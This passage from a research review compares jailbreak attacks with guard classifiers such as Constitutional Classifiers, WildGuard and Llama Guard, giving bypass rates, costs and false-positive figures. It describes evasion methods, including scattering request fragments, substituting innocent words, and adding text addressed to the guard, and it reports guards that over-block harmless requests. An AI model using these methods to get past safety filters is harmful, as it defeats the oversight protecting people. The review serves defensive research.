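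Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions, which stood in for dangerous ones. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with its maximum amount of reasoning. GCG caused almost no loss in any of the models. It leaves the question intact and adds a suffix that the models could apparently ignore. More than half of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models had trouble decoding.

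That study doesn't cover PAP or COLD-Attack. It included only jailbreaks that don't need a language model to write them, which excludes PAP. Its results therefore don't show whether persuasion still weakens recent models' answers.

A direct test would compare the answers that an output filter passes with those it blocks, but none of these experiments on answer quality does this. In the PRP experiments on Vicuna 33B, 64% of PAP attempts succeeded with Llama 2 70B as the filter and 12% with GPT-3.5. If the answers were the same in both tests, the filters disagreed about at least 52% of all attempts. Either Llama 2 70B passed many harmful answers or GPT-3.5 blocked many mild ones, and only a careful reading of those answers could show which. Mild answers can't explain evasion of an input filter, since it runs before the model answers.

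### The six causes and the four attacks

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the factor on that attack, though not always with a filter in place. "Inferred" means the conclusion comes from how the attack works or from results for a different attack.

| Possible cause | GCG | COLD-Attack | PAP | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request stays readable | Measured: it does, but suffixes still lower detection | Inferred: it does in the continuation form, which should help an input filter | Inferred: rewording should make the request harder to recognise | Inferred: the harmful answer stays readable, but added text changes the label |
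| Text looks unnatural | Measured: perplexity filters catch most suffixes made on Vicuna, but fewer made on Llama 3 | Measured: a perplexity filter made no difference | Inferred: fluent prompts should pass a perplexity filter | Inferred: an input filter should notice the unusual prompt |
| Model optimised against | Measured: suffixes aimed at a guard evade it more often | Inferred: aiming the search at a guard should help | Inferred: tuning to a chat model gives little advantage over a filter | Measured: text aimed at guards greatly raises success |
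| What the classifier reads | Measured: small differences between input and output filters | Inferred: an output filter should be less affected by the added passage | Inferred: an output filter avoids the persuasion unless the answer repeats it | Inferred: reading the prompt could help the filter or mislead it |
| Threshold | Measured: no change between 0.25 and 0.03 in one small test of GCG-style prompts | Inferred: a perplexity threshold low enough to work would block many harmless texts | Inferred: a lower threshold may help if PAP prompts get low but distinct scores | Inferred: a lower threshold should make the label harder to change |
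| Less harmful answer | Measured: almost no loss in recent Claude models | Inferred: the added passage may distract the target model | Measured: StrongREJECT and HarmBench disagree | Inferred: some loss is likely, as with the later staged attack |

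## Classifiers trained to resist jailbreaks

A classifier trained only on plainly worded examples may recognise a harmful request but miss the same request in a metaphor or a story. Since 2024, developers have tried to fix this by adding jailbreaks to the training data.

### What attack examples teach

Suppose a training set contains one harmful request in plain English, in French and inside a role-play, each labeled "unsafe". The varied wording pushes the classifier to rely on the content the versions share. But if role-play appears only around harmful requests, the classifier can also label these examples correctly by treating all role-play as unsafe. It would then catch known jailbreaks, but block harmless fiction and miss harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, so the training data also needs harmless requests in the same forms.

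*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic produces such data. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates or paraphrases both the harmful and the harmless texts, or wraps them in known jailbreaks. It also uses another program to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

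At a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers caught more jailbreaks as the training data grew, and generally as the team used more kinds of alteration. Larger classifiers also did better.

### WildGuard and GuardReasoner

WildGuard, whose training data includes adversarial prompts, came out in June 2024. According to Young, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4% when used as a filter on a chat model. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before it outputs a label, followed in January 2025.

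Wang and colleagues tested both independently. Besides catching nearly all GCG prompts, the two models did far better than the original Llama Guard on jailbreaks that people had written by hand. These are the bypass rates as input filters:

| Input filter | Handwritten jailbreaks | LLM-Fuzzer | Requests in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 68% | 95.2% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 0% | 79.7% |
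| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 2% | 34.9% |

LLM-Fuzzer automatically varies handwritten jailbreaks, so its prompts resemble the ones in the first column. The handwritten jailbreaks come from a public collection, and developers may have trained the newer guards on some of them. The Bengali requests are disguised only by their language, and WildGuard still missed four out of five. Its training on attacks evidently didn't make up for its weak Bengali. The guards also differ in ways other than their attack examples, so the table can't show how much of the improvement those examples caused.

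Both newer guards block a fair amount of harmless text. Wang and colleagues rescaled the false positive rates on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so that the worst guardrail (22.1%) scored 0 and the best scored 1. As input filters, WildGuard scored 0.46 and GuardReasoner 0.56, which implies false positive rates of about 12% and 10% if the best rate was close to zero. Rates on ordinary traffic should be lower, because few real users write prompts like these.

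GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate of the 13 guardrails, but it used the most graphics memory and was among the slowest. Most of the others added no more than half a second to a reply. When Wang and colleagues averaged scores for security, speed, memory and false positives, GuardReasoner's input version ranked last and Prompt Guard ranked first, even though Prompt Guard let through 94% of TAP prompts. This average gives memory as much weight as attack success, which few operators would do.

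### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system from January 2025 has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token, so the service can cut off an answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues name GCG among the attacks it counters. An attacker might get around it by asking for an encoded answer, so Anthropic also trained the input classifier on prompts that try to elicit one.

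The team first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively took part, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. No report got fully detailed answers to more than five.

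The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed innocent, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. As with PAP, a reworded question may get a less harmful answer, so these reports probably overstate what the attackers gained.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it far too strict for a real service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose methods and alterations did not appear in the altered training examples. The share that succeeded fell from 86% with the chat model alone to under 5% with the classifiers. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations,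 though it rose more on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chat model.

The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested only the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on a later system that faced only automated tests. Those tests are still useful evidence about learning, because the classifiers caught most attacks of kinds they hadn't trained on. However, the team used its jailbreak collection to choose the two classifiers' thresholds, which may have helped a little.

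### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and having the target model put them together. An attacker could also have the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones. The answer then looked harmless to the output classifier, which couldn't see the prompt that explained the substitution.

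These attacks made the target model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. These relative drops, called jailbreak taxes, were 34% and 56%. Cunningham and colleagues worried that, because the two taxes differed so much, attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability even less.

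Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. This first classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, this first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the target model has already computed while writing its answer. If a_t stands for those numbers at token t, the probe's score is:

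z_t = w · a_t + b

Training sets the values of w and b. For a 27-billion-parameter chat model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about eight billion.

The probe has to decide while the answer is still unfinished, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with the same harmless sentence as an innocent one, and a probe trained to match the label at every token would learn to be suspicious of that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the errors unequal weights. With z̄_t for the averaged score, the weight at token t is:

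weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄_s) over all scored tokens s)

If the averaged scores at three points are −4, −4 and 2, the last point gets 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a single mistaken high score gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages such false alarms.

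The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four systems that people attacked for bounties. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the usual detail.

| System | Relative cost | Share of real traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
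|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is that the final system needs much less compute than the separate classifiers. If those classifiers again added about 24% to the compute needed to run the chat model, the final system would add less than 1%.

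The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different chat models, and the team changed the target questions and bounties partway through. No participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier sequence either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

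Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the previous year's figure of 0.38 percentage points, but they measured a rate of 0.073% for the separate classifiers. The drop from 0.073% is about a third, and two of the more compute-intensive designs did slightly better. None of these figures is strictly a false positive rate, because some of the flagged messages may have been harmful.

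### Attacks aimed at five guard models

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took rules from more than 150 safety policies and generated over 100,000 examples that break or follow them. For their attack test, they kept only the harmful examples that five strong guard models all caught, then added adversarial text to each one.

The added text started as a false claim that the harm categories had changed, an unrelated reasoning task, or instructions addressed to the guard model. PAIR and AutoDAN, the automatic methods described earlier, then refined it. The test did not use GCG, COLD-Attack, PAP or PRP, though its attacks, like PRP, were meant to change the guard model's label. There was no target model, so what Kang and colleagues call attack success is a bypass rate.

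| Guard model | Average bypass rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o with moderation instructions | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

Granite Guardian had some of the best scores on the same benchmark without attacks, so a guard's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor predictor of how well it will do under attack.

WildGuard's lead is consistent with its training on adversarial prompts and doesn't seem to come from blocking a lot of harmless text. Its bypass rates were lowest in finance (3.6%) and law (3.8%). Its published scores imply that it blocked only about 1% of harmless examples in finance and 3% in law, assuming harmful and harmless examples were equally common. Its bypass rate was highest (35.6%) on European data protection rules, where it seems to have blocked about 80% of harmless examples.

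The test didn't include harmless examples with the same adversarial text, so WildGuard may have detected the attack text, the harmful content, or both. This matters to operators because a guard that relies on the attack text will miss a new kind of attack.

All five guards resisted attacks better in the most severe categories. Kang and colleagues tested this on examples based on the EU AI Act, where WildGuard's bypass rate was close to zero for practices the law bans outright and clearly higher for less strictly regulated ones. They suggest that the banned practices are easier to recognise and that guards get less training on the others. Severe examples may also start with scores far above the threshold, so an attack has to lower them further. The finding comes from one field of law and may not hold for weapons or violence.

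### Llama Guard 4 and the size of a guard

Kang and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's guard, but only without attacks. On rules from Instagram, its average F1 score was 60.5%, about twice the first Llama Guard's 29.4%. Yet it caught only 3.8% of violations of the EU AI Act and 3.4% of violations of data protection rules, so most such requests would pass it without any attack.

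A newer or larger guard isn't always better. On this benchmark, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 score than the eight-billion-parameter version, and Young ranked them in the same order. But the small model's scores imply that only about half of the items it flagged on a balanced set were harmful, which is no better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues tested size more fairly by training five classifiers of different sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently did better.

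### Public prompts and new ones

Young's November 2025 comparison of public and newly written prompts directly tests whether guards have learned known attacks. All the guards scored lower on the new prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B dropped the most. However, Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even if it had learned no attacks.

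The published totals allow a fairer comparison of how many harmful prompts each guard caught, but only as a range, because Young doesn't give separate scores for the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
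| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The apparent 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three guards that did best on public prompts still lost at least 30 points and ended up close to the weaker Granite model. We would expect this if much of their advantage came from familiarity with published jailbreaks. If they had mainly learned to recognise harm, more of that advantage should have carried over to new wording.

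Familiarity may not explain the whole loss, because Young wrote the new prompts to sound professional, with business or research purposes. Some may not be harmful. One published example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, and a guard could reasonably allow it. Several guards may have lost points because their classifications differed from Young's labels.

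The 47 prompts with a research purpose are the closest to PAP in this test, although no program rewrote them to be persuasive. On average, the guards judged 74% of these prompts "safe", compared with 87% of the 28 prompts with a business purpose. These results suggest that stating a respectable purpose still gets prompts past many recent guards.

Young also noticed that two guards sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. An operator can limit the damage by blocking any exchange where the guard returns no valid label.

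### Fixed attacks and attacks made for the defence

New prompts are a harder test than public ones, but they still don't adapt to the classifier. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to the classifier. It used a single forbidden topic, bomb-making, to make the defender's task as easy as possible. People, rather than an automatic judge, assessed the answers by a strict standard.

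For each classifier and attack, they lowered the classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, then measured the percentage of ordinary AlpacaEval requests it would also block. They considered a defence broken if that figure exceeded 5%.

| Classifier | Fixed jailbreaks | Adapted PAIR | Indirect requests written by hand | Text addressed to the classifier | PRP's search method |
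|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral version | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 version | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o version | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | not tested |

All five classifiers could stop the 321 fixed jailbreaks without blocking any ordinary requests, but each failed against at least one of the other attacks. Three of the classifiers and some of the fixed jailbreaks came from HarmBench, so familiarity may again have helped. The attack in the last column uses PRP's search, which makes it an independent test of one of this report's four attacks. It broke all four classifiers the researchers tried it on.

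In the same study, Wang, Hughes and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench. PAIR had drawn 338 suspicious answers from the original model, but it drew only one from the three trained versions combined, and that was a false alarm. PAIR's prompts resemble the training examples, which probably explains the improvement. Indirect requests written by hand looked quite different, and they still succeeded in one, five and six out of ten tries on the three versions. These were target models, but classifiers trained on attacks should show the same pattern.

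The researchers also built their own classifier, which has GPT-4o read the whole exchange and work through a checklist. They repeatedly improved its instructions in response to attacks, including six that succeeded out of more than 3,000 attempts by outside participants. The final version withstood all four kinds of attack in the right-hand columns and wrongly flagged 0.12% of ordinary requests. It then missed one of the 321 fixed jailbreaks, a handwritten one that all five existing classifiers had caught.
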